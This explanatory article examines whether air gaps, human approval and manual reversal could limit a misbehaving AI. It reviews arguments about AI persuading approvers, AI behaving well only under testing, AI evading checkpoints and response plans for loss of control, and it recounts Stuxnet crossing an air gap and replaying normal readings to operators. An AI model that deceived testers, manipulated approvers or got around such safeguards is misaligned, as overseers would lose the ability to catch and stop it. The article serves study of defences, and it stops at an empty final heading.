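# Air gaps, human approval and manual reversal as safeguards for critical infrastructure against AI-driven harm

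## How air gaps, multi-person approval and manual reversal work

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers lives or the economy, such as power, water, payments and defence. The organisations that run these systems protect them partly with safeguards that do not depend on any one computer working as intended. An air gap prevents harm by leaving vital machines with no network connection to the outside. Multi-person approval requires two or more people to agree before a dangerous action goes ahead. If harm still occurs, manual reversal lets people undo a system's effects, for example by cancelling trades or restoring a backup.

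Some writers argue that air gaps, multi-person approval and manual reversal would limit the damage from a misbehaving AI, meaning one that acts against its operators' intentions, whether through error or through aims of its own. These measures were designed to guard against accidents, disloyal insiders and human attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists hostile governments, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, intruders, natural disasters and human error among the sources of threat, but does not list misbehaving AI.

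### Operational technology and office IT

Operational technology (OT) is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve, the screens in a power company's control room, or the system that runs a building's heating. Office IT handles information, such as email, invoices and personnel files. The two increasingly use the same kinds of hardware and software, but an office IT failure usually delays business, while an OT failure can kill people and destroy machinery. OT security therefore puts safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last, whereas office security programmes typically put confidentiality first.

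OT is also harder to keep up to date. An office can restart a computer at almost any time, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install a software fix, and both the vendor and the plant need to test the fix thoroughly first. OT often lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Some lasts more than 20 years, by which time the manufacturer may have stopped issuing fixes. A plant can therefore run for years on machines with known weaknesses, which makes keeping outsiders away from them more important than it would be in an office.

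Early OT was largely isolated by default because it ran on specialised equipment that used its own protocols. Companies later connected it to their office networks so that they could see production figures on office computers and give engineers remote access. NIST concludes that air gaps and similar traditional measures are no longer enough by themselves.

### From air gap to firewall

The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body that sets security policy for military and intelligence computers, defines an air gap as a separation between two systems in which there is no physical connection and people move any data by hand. Data still crosses the gap, because people have to bring in software updates and take out records, often on a USB stick or a laptop. The gap blocks a live connection, so nobody outside can send a command, watch what happens and send another, but it does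 not block whatever people carry in.

Isolation also creates ongoing problems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that isolated systems fall behind on updates, become harder to monitor from outside, and face a greater risk from infected removable media because staff now rely on such media to move data.

A data diode is a less drastic barrier that lets data pass between networks in one direction only. The limit is in the hardware, so no change of settings can make it work both ways. Companies commonly put one at the boundary between the plant and the office, pointing outward, so that managers can watch the plant's output live but no message from the office network can get back through the diode. This also means engineers cannot use that link to fix anything remotely. Some software relies on acknowledgements of what it sends, and a badly planned diode can disrupt a plant by cutting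 off those replies. An outward-facing diode also does nothing to keep the plant's data secret. An inward-facing one would, but it would let commands in.

Firewalls are the most common barrier and the most flexible. A firewall filters traffic by rules its owner writes, and it can allow traffic in both directions. NIST recommends arranging a network in levels, with machinery at the bottom and the office at the top, and permitting connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer cannot connect directly to a valve controller. A harmful instruction can still pass over a permitted connection, and a mistake in the rules can open a path that nobody intended. Practice varies considerably on outbound traffic, for which NIST advises rules as strict as those for inbound traffic.

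Another option is planned isolation, in which a system normally stays connected but its operators have prepared to disconnect it and keep it running. Australia's CI Fortify guidance distinguishes this kind of isolation from separation, which means sharing no equipment with other networks. Until someone disconnects the system, only the diode or firewall already in place protects it.

### Approval by more than one person

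Multi-person approval requires two or more people for an action. Armed forces call it the two-person rule, and banks call it the four-eyes principle. In a bank, one clerk might enter a large payment and a second clerk might release it.

Official guidance gives two-person approval a fairly narrow purpose. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, describes it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders, because one dishonest employee cannot act alone. Two could still collude, so the catalogue suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring a second approval where public safety may need an immediate response, since the wait can itself do harm.

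The Committee on National Security Systems' definition of two-person control also requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A second approver who cannot do this still makes it harder for a thief to act alone, but catches few mistakes.

How many mistakes a competent second approver catches depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each misses a given error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0, one person's miss says nothing about the other's. At r = 1, they always miss together. The probability that both miss the error is then:

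p² + r·p(1−p)

The first term is the chance that two independent people both slip. The second is the extra chance that comes from shared blind spots. With p = 0.1, so that each approver misses one error in ten, the results are:

| Correlation r | Calculation | Both miss | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 100 |

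One approver alone would let 100 errors through. A second approver would catch 90 of them if fully independent of the first, 45 if their mistakes are half-correlated, and none if both always miss the same errors.

Some correlation seems likely, because two approvers usually look at the same screen, have had the same training and work under the same deadline. They may also share automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An organisation can reduce r by giving the second person a separate source of information, such as a gauge reading or a phone call to the customer, though it will rarely know the value of r.

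The value of p matters just as much, and 0.1 is a figure for ordinary slips. Someone who deliberately makes a bad request look routine raises p. If each approver misses 90% of well-disguised requests, two fully independent approvers both miss 81% of them, and three all miss about 73%. Showing the approvers better evidence therefore probably does more good against deception than adding more approvers.

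### In the loop and on the loop

A computer system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Having an operator "in the loop" differs from having one "on the loop" in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose software tries to switch off a power line while the operator is away from the desk. If the operator is in the loop, the line stays on because the software needs approval to act. If the operator is on the loop, the line goes off because the software proceeds unless someone stops it.

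Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, place these two arrangements on a scale of four and match each to work in critical infrastructure:

- Full automation, with no routine human part, suits tasks such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow.
- A human on the loop suits steady running and predictive maintenance.
- A human in the loop suits decisions with severe consequences, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service after a failure.
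- A human in command sets the goals, safety limits and rules within which the machine works, which suits crises that nobody foresaw.

Sharma and Pursiainen treat these as ideal types, and expect real systems to switch between them or run several at once. So a claim to have "a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies which actions it covers. The same grid operator may personally approve every reconnection after a blackout but have no part in the automatic balancing that happens every second.

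Requiring approval delays every action, including urgent and harmless ones. Supervision avoids this delay but works only if the person notices trouble, understands it and steps in before the harm is done. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators, who may then respond late or misread what they see.

### Undoing, running by hand, and finality

Manual reversal means people undoing a system's effects. For example, someone who deletes a folder of photographs by mistake can restore it from last night's backup. For industrial systems, NIST advises deciding in advance which files to back up, how often, how many copies to make, where to keep them and for how long. Read-only storage stops later changes to a copy. A hash (a short string computed from a file's contents) shows whether a copy has changed, because a changed file gives a different string.

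A backup has two limits. It restores data only up to the last good copy, so restoring from a nightly backup can lose a day's work. It also can't repair equipment. Engineers can reload the program that ran a pump, but if the pump has burnt out, they have to replace it.

Manual operation means running equipment by hand when its control computers aren't working or can't be trusted. Pulling the release cord to open an electric garage door during a power cut is an everyday example. Industrial plants have hand-turned valves and physical breaker switches for the same purpose, along with mechanical gauges that still give a true reading when the digital display is blank or wrong. Some non-digital devices need no operator, such as a relief valve that opens when pressure passes a set value. Manual controls are slower than the computers they replace. Staff may have to travel to a remote site to use them,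 and NIST tells organisations to account for that time when judging how much protection such controls give.

Reversing a payment or trade also has a legal limit, called finality, which is the point after which nobody has the right to cancel it. If a tenant schedules the rent for Friday and notices on Thursday that the account number is wrong, the tenant can cancel the payment and lose nothing. Once the payment is final, getting the money back depends on the recipient's goodwill or on a court. Finality protects recipients, who can safely spend money only when they know that nobody will take it back. Setting it later gives everyone more time to correct mistakes but leaves recipients unsure of their money for longer.

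### How much damage happens before a stop

Reversal starts once somebody has stopped the trouble, and the amount there is to repair depends on how long the stop took. As a rough rule:

damage ≈ rate of damage × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

People can respond fast enough to a slow failure, even when they have to drive to the site. In an invented example, a faulty controller drains a reservoir of 5,000 cubic metres at 2 cubic metres a minute. The operator notices after 30 minutes, spends 10 minutes working out what to do, and needs 50 minutes to drive to the site and close a valve by hand. In those 90 minutes, the reservoir loses 180 cubic metres, under 4% of its water.

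Suppose a faulty trading program loses $200,000 a second. The staff respond much faster than the reservoir's operator. They notice within 60 seconds, decide in 30 and shut the program down in 10, but the loss is still $20 million. If they did all of this in 11 seconds, it would be $2.2 million. An automatic rule that halted the program after one second would limit it to $200,000. Cancelling the trades may recover much of the money if they are not yet final, but otherwise the loss may well be permanent.

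The rule assumes a steady rate, but some failures speed up as they spread from one machine to the next. If the rate of damage doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 512 times its starting level after the reservoir operator's 90 minutes. In that case, about half of the damage occurs in the last ten minutes before the stop, and another ten minutes' delay would roughly double the total. Requiring two signatures for an emergency shutdown adds this kind of delay, so an organisation might reasonably require two people to start a dangerous process but let either of them stop it.

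## The argument that these safeguards would limit a misbehaving AI

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means building AI systems whose goals match what their developers or users intend. Some writers think alignment gets too much attention. They argue that an AI with harmful goals would still need some means of doing harm, and that people can guard the power stations, weapons and payment systems it would need. On this view, air gaps, human approval and manual reversal would be worth having even if alignment failed.

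### Keeping people in control of physical assets

The journalist Timothy B. Lee called this position "physicalism" in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI. He contrasted it with what he called "singularism", the view that an AI far more capable than people would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Lee found much of singularism plausible, including the idea that AI could eventually match human thinking and then speed up its own improvement, but he doubted that intelligence alone would give it power. He argued that taking over the world requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would initially control none of them.

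Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of bomb, but he could not build one alone. The US government needed tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars to build it, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use it. Lee argues that an AI that thought of a new weapon would need similar help and would probably struggle to keep control of the weapon afterwards. It would also need people to repair power lines and replace failed servers, because in 2023 Lee saw few if any robots that could do such work. He expected robots to improve over decades, slowly enough for people to change course.

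Lee therefore wanted people to keep control of the physical world. He endorsed a proposal from Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, to air-gap safety-critical systems and have on-site workers control them. He also wanted armed forces to keep human operators in control of drones and other weapons. For self-driving cars, he suggested a manual override, or a limit on their number if nobody could secure them.

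Lee was reassured by past attacks. He asked Middelsteadt for the most important recent hacks with physical effects, and got three from the previous 15 years: a computer worm in Iran's nuclear programme, a 2015 power cut in Ukraine that utility workers reversed within hours, and a 2021 ransomware attack that closed the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States for a few days. Lee concluded that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would still be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. "Nuisance" seems too mild a word for about 20 such attacks a year, though the harm would still fall far short of human extinction. The estimate also assumes that the attacks happen separately, whereas several at once could leave too few repair crews to deal with them all.

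### Controls that do not need a person at every step

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reach a similar position by separating capability from power. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Loss of control requires a further step, in which capable systems acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe, and they think people can block that step. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and computer security:

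- A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. Traffic lights that flash red when their controller breaks are an everyday example.
- A circuit breaker stops operations automatically once a measurement passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far.
- Least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires. An AI that forecasts electricity demand might read meter data but have no means of switching off a power line.
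- Reversible actions are ones that people can later undo.

Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of requiring human approval for every action. They expect it to cancel most of the benefit of automation, so that either the approver starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business. If an AI agent proposed 5,000 changes a day and a proper check took two minutes, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. One person working the same shift would have less than six seconds for each change.

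This objection doesn't rule out requiring human approval for a few grave actions. For other actions, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, along with monitoring that calls in people when a system behaves unexpectedly. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in parts of nuclear reactor control, they want narrow automatic tools to do the fast work while people control the overall system. They explicitly exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis, so their essay doesn't directly support claims about weapons, which Lee's essay does cover.

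Michael Borella argued on the patent-law blog Patent Docs in March 2026 that the most consequential uses of AI will continue to need humans in the loop, because these fields tolerate essentially no error. He imagines an AI that manages the construction of a nuclear power plant and gets 2% of its decisions wrong, which would mean 400 errors over 20,000 decisions. But a reviewer who missed one error in ten would still let 40 of the 400 through, and someone who checks thousands of mostly correct decisions may well miss more.

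Borella also expected regulation, lawsuits and public opposition to restrict AI's authority, and he thought technical progress was slowing. His claim about progress now looks weak. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry that year. But a model that is good at mathematics may not be able to run a reactor without mistakes, so Borella could still be right about reliability.

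In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case for relying on more than alignment in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI has effects more than capabilities do. They also call resilience the most neglected defence today, conceding that much of the protection they want does not yet exist.

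### Four premises

These writers disagree about details, but the argument needs four things to be true:

1. An AI can do serious harm only by way of guarded systems.
2. The safeguards are really in place on those systems.
3. The safeguards hold against a capable and persistent AI.
4. People notice harm in time and can undo it.

The argument can still hold if the safeguards partly fail. Staff who notice within minutes that an AI has got past a barrier may still be able to limit the damage. But safeguards make no difference to harm that doesn't involve the systems they protect.

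Biological weapons are the main published example of harm that might bypass infrastructure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats them as the most concrete catastrophic risk, because an AI could help a person design a pathogen without acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials and equipment, which suppliers can track and screen. Those controls guard another physical system, so the reply extends the argument for safeguards more than it refutes it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about rising inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press, which air gaps would not prevent.

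Whether the safeguards exist in practice depends partly on money and administration. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe many power grids, hospitals, schools and small government agencies as under-defended. Better defences require legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government has a poor record at this. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default.

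The strength of the safeguards depends heavily on how capable an AI one has in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse a related argument that they call Checkpoints for Intervention. According to it, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could have stopped:

- building the superintelligence
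- giving up control of the resources it needs
- fully automating the economy
- granting it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to shut it down once it became a threat

Swoboda and colleagues think that no checkpoint is promising once a superintelligence has been built. By the definition they use, such a system greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion. It could therefore acquire resources or access that nobody had granted it, and it would anticipate attempts to shut it down. They see more hope in preventing one from being built, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger or agree to stop. No leading AI company adopted the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

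Much of this objection follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a system that outdoes people at nearly everything would presumably outdo them at getting past safeguards too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and compare AI with people who have AI tools. Neither position settles how well an air gap or an approval rule would restrain a system that is better than people at some relevant tasks and worse at others.

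### Whether an AI could persuade people to help

Approval rules rely on people, so an AI that could persuade them might not need to get past any technical safeguards. Lee thinks this would be harder than many writers assume, because people trust old friends more than strangers and in-person conversations tend to persuade better than calls or emails. He says an AI might trick some people into sending money or revealing secrets, but a takeover would need conspirators who worked for months or years and hid the work from their families.

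Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticise earlier tests for requiring too little of participants. Some measured only whether participants believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, participants were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

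Later evidence is less reassuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

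These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI is a weak persuader. They are less relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since people often give to charity willingly and the listener in a debate has nothing to lose. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These are closer to acts against self-interest, but the link does not establish how much the chatbots contributed. A test with trained plant operators or bank staff, who had something to lose and a colleague to consult, would be more informative than any of this evidence.

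Lee may also overestimate how much human help a misbehaving AI would need. A takeover might need loyal conspirators, but an approval rule can fail when an honest person makes one bad decision. A second approver with separate evidence would make such a failure less likely.

Another reply accepts that some persuasion will succeed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws on work at the research organisation RAND that proposes basing security on physical and mathematical limits, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Such security would push a hostile AI towards methods with a significant chance of failure or discovery, including persuasion. Each attempt would give people a chance to notice, which helps only if employees report strange requests and somebody investigates them.

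### AI with authority inside the guarded systems

An air gap offers little protection against an AI that the operator has installed on the isolated system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that organisations are already giving AI access to consequential decisions. Its main example is the US armed forces, which use AI widely. The Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic for access to its leading model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons.

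Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations outside the military to be more careful. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail early. They also point out that organisations adopt new methods slowly where errors have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessments of criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

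Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to explain why adoption is slow, but the example also shows that hospitals adopted a tool whose tests were misleading. The tool, made by the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

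An AI that behaved well only during testing would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep defences outside the model in case detection fails. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the problem may have no engineering solution, and that competition rewards companies for moving ahead before they have one.

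Competition can reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that, of the four self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo had the strongest safety record and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. They contrast this with social media, where it is much harder to trace harm to a particular product. Infrastructure may be more like cars, because a power cut is easy to see. But a grid operator could run a flawed AI for years before the flaw caused a power cut, and would have little commercial reason to fix it in the meantime.

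Slow adoption also does not restrain outside attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their later essay that an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

### The loss of human skill and authority

Safeguards can also weaken over years without an attack or any hostile intent. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual process in which important sectors come to depend on AI, people lose the skills to manage without it, and institutions stop overseeing it effectively. In an electricity company, for instance, the manual controls might still work and pass equipment inspections long after the last person who had used them in an emergency had retired.

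Authority can weaken in the same way. Staff may keep the formal right to switch an AI off but hesitate to use it because too much depends on the AI. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that shutting down an AI could cause widespread disruption once power grids and financial networks relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying, monitoring and controlling what it does. They compare this with industrialisation, when factory workers moved from manual labour towards running machines. They recognise a constant temptation to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but think the resulting errors would deter companies and that regulation would be a further check.

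Even if their prediction comes true, people who monitor a machine all day may lose the ability to do its work, which manual operation requires. Regular exercises with the automation switched off would probably preserve more skill than monitoring alone, though they take time and carry some risk.

### Detecting and disabling dangerous AI

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity. They call the last one oversight. Air gaps and approval rules are mostly forms of oversight, since they give people a chance to stop a dangerous system that already exists.

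Cappelen and colleagues think oversight is unlikely to succeed for long because every method depends on something fallible. A person who must approve an AI's use of infrastructure or weapons may fail to notice a dangerous request, and a shutdown switch may not work. Small risks then add up. If oversight has the same independent chance q of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

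1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the yearly risk q is 0.1%, the total chance is about 3% over 30 years, 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000 years. To keep the total below 5% for 1,000 years, people would have to keep the yearly risk to about one in 20,000.

The conclusion depends heavily on the time span. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, while a power company plans for decades and hopes to avoid blackouts, not extinction. A safeguard could be very good by the company's standard and still be hopeless by theirs. The assumption of a constant yearly risk may also be wrong, since more capable AI could raise the risk, or people could lower it by using AI to improve their defences.

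Cappelen and colleagues doubt that better defences would solve the problem. They expect safety and danger to advance at uneven rates, so that new capabilities sometimes arrive before anyone can control them. They also think that each time oversight made systems safe, developers would respond by building more powerful ones, which that oversight could fail to control.

Even unreliable oversight reduces the risk in their calculations. They treat the four ways to survive as successive layers of protection, and find the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. In one example, an optimist gives the layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, with oversight last. Without oversight, the chance of destruction would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Adding oversight lowers it by two fifths, to 21.6%, even though oversight fails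 more often than it works. These inputs are only illustrations.

Cappelen and colleagues also warn that a successful safeguard could prevent an accident that would have led to a ban on more powerful AI. In their example, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them defeats the safeguard and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they acknowledge that the lost chance of a ban is hard to estimate. They think a near miss could also be enough to bring about a ban, so one answer would be to investigate and publicise near misses as seriously as disasters.

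### Preparing for an AI that is already out of control

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent loss of control, in which an AI operates without anyone able to control it and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Much less work covers how to respond once this happens. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to such events, and that company safety policies had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They wrote that firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI gained significant resources before anyone noticed.

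An operator may see something odd but not know whether it is serious enough to justify a shutdown, or who has the authority to order one. This weakens the premise that people will notice harm in time and undo it. Somani and colleagues recommend agreed criteria for detection, clear procedures for raising the alarm and regular exercises.

Gruetzemacher offers a more detailed plan. He separates accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. For accidents he favours circuit breakers, which operators can prepare in advance and reset quickly. Against a deliberate adversary he favours steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is over. He matches both kinds of response to three classes of incident:

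| Class | Response to an accident | Response to a deliberate adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic shutoffs and required human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Division or shutdown of networks and denial of computing power |
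| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers relatively easy to introduce because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear plants already use them. He wants the breakers to disconnect the AI by default if they fail. He generally advises against using them for the most severe class because a false alarm would do so much harm. Even after an AI has been stopped, the danger may return if people restore networks and power before removing the threat.

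The most severe response could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so leaders might wait too long to order it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to make food and medicine supplies more secure and arrange backup power in advance, so that shutdowns would do less harm. Planned isolation and manual operation could serve the same purpose. If a water company can run its pumps without the internet, for example, officials can cut the connection earlier and on weaker evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would do less damage.

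## The Natanz enrichment plant and malware on an isolated industrial network

Stuxnet is the best-known case of malware reaching machinery on a network with no internet connection. It targeted the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran and became public in 2010. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without an air strike. Aanonsen cautions that the public record depends on secretive and selective sources, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

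### The plant and its losses

Natanz uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so Iran linked them in groups of 164, called cascades. It had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009. The computers that controlled them had no internet connection, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank. The Stuxnet malware still reached the plant, because data and equipment had to cross the air gap.

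Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the peak number. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in February 2010 that 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant were out of use. Officials close to the agency put normal breakage at Natanz at up to 10% a year, or about 220 machines a quarter for a plant of this size. If most of the 1,000 broke within a single quarter, as the inspectors' reports suggest, the rate was four or five times the usual one.

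That doesn't prove that Stuxnet broke them. Albright and colleagues also consider a bad batch of parts, though that wouldn't explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. Langner (2013) has a similar reservation in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, one of the most detailed studies of the malware, because nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers it infected. In November 2010, President Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Both had an obvious reason to play down the damage.

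The plant withstood the losses fairly well. Its output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, although it stayed far below the machines' design capacity. Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 ready for use. Iran kept so many in reserve because its centrifuges were unreliable, and it had designed the plant so that staff could replace broken ones quickly, which also helped the plant cope with sabotage.

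Langner puts the delay at two years. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports the think tank's later conclusion that the malware helped slow the nuclear programme but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. Both could be roughly right, because a plant can keep producing while its expansion falls behind.

The reserve was also limited. According to the think tank's figures in Iran Times, Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had installed about 9,000, lost about 1,000 in routine operation and then lost 1,000 more. That would leave materials for another 1,000 to 4,000, so a second loss on the same scale could have been much harder to recover from.

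### More than two years without a diagnosis

An early version of the malware was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Somebody submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning service that year, but Langner reports that no antivirus company understood what it was. Outside researchers did not work out its purpose until 2010. Nearly all of the delay at Natanz came from the time it took to notice the attack rather than the time it took to decide how to respond.

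Aanonsen writes that control room operators saw readings from weeks earlier, when the centrifuges had been running normally, and that managers blamed the breakages on human error. Langner thinks instead that only the early version of the malware replayed old readings, but he agrees that any display of centrifuge speeds would also have looked normal during the later attacks.

Staff at the plant were used to seeing centrifuges fail, which made the damage harder to recognise, and they may have investigated later than staff at a more reliable plant would have. According to the think tank's 2013 analysis, the early attack could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough at once to arouse suspicion.

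Evidence from outside the control system could have helped. Langner thinks workers in the centrifuge hall might have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Otherwise the operators seem to have had little to check their screens against, or at least no reason to check.

Iran also learned much of what had happened from foreigners. A former member of its national computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed his published findings. Even so, Iran probably limited the damage by shutting down cascades for months, according to the think tank's account in Iran Times. Operators can reduce harm by switching off machines that behave strangely, even if nobody knows the cause.

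### Other malware for isolated networks

Stuxnet was unusual in damaging equipment, but other attackers have built malware for isolated networks. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of such attempts and, as SecurityWeek reported, counted 17 sets of espionage tools, four of which had appeared in the previous year. All 17 depended on removable drives. The review covered only tools that kept up a hidden exchange of data across the gap, so it would have excluded malware that crossed once and then worked alone.

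The count doesn't measure how often air gaps fail, because it includes only tools that researchers found, and nobody knows how many isolated networks attackers tried and failed to enter. The four in one year may reflect better detection as well as more attacks. Still, 17 tools is a small number for 15 years, probably partly because few attackers can attack isolated networks and partly because many go unnoticed.

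ESET concluded that air gaps add protection but are "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and careless habits. It added that security software can stop these tools from exploiting several weaknesses, but only if staff keep the software up to date, which is harder on an air-gapped network.

TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET investigation of a group called GoldenJackal, which stole information from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions. As with the 17 earlier sets of tools, the purpose was spying. Stealing documents requires much less knowledge of the target than damaging a centrifuge does, so these cases are better evidence that malware can cross an air gap than that it can then do physical harm.

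### Control systems on the open internet

Many industrial systems have no air gap. The *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) by Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, reports roughly 134,000 industrial control machines that anyone online can find. About 70% of them are on consumer and mobile networks. Registration records for those connections often name the telephone company rather than the organisation that runs the equipment, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may have no way to warn its owner.

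The number of exposed systems does not seem to be falling. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, found about 30,000 more in 2024 than three years earlier. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports a roughly flat count over 2025, based on separate scans. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives a larger figure, but it counts services, and one machine can run several, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline since then.

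These scans are a poor measure of how many supposed air gaps are real. Some owners connected their equipment on purpose and never claimed it was isolated. The scans also miss indirect connections, such as a controller that isn't visible from the internet but shares a network with an office computer that is. To find out whether a gap exists, an owner has to inspect the site and trace its connections.

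Weak separation can have immediate consequences. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026. In the city of Braham they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and the treatment plant. In Plymouth, mobile connections failed at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Days later, federal agencies told water companies to protect their industrial controllers and named particular models.

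### The key switch at Petro Rabigh

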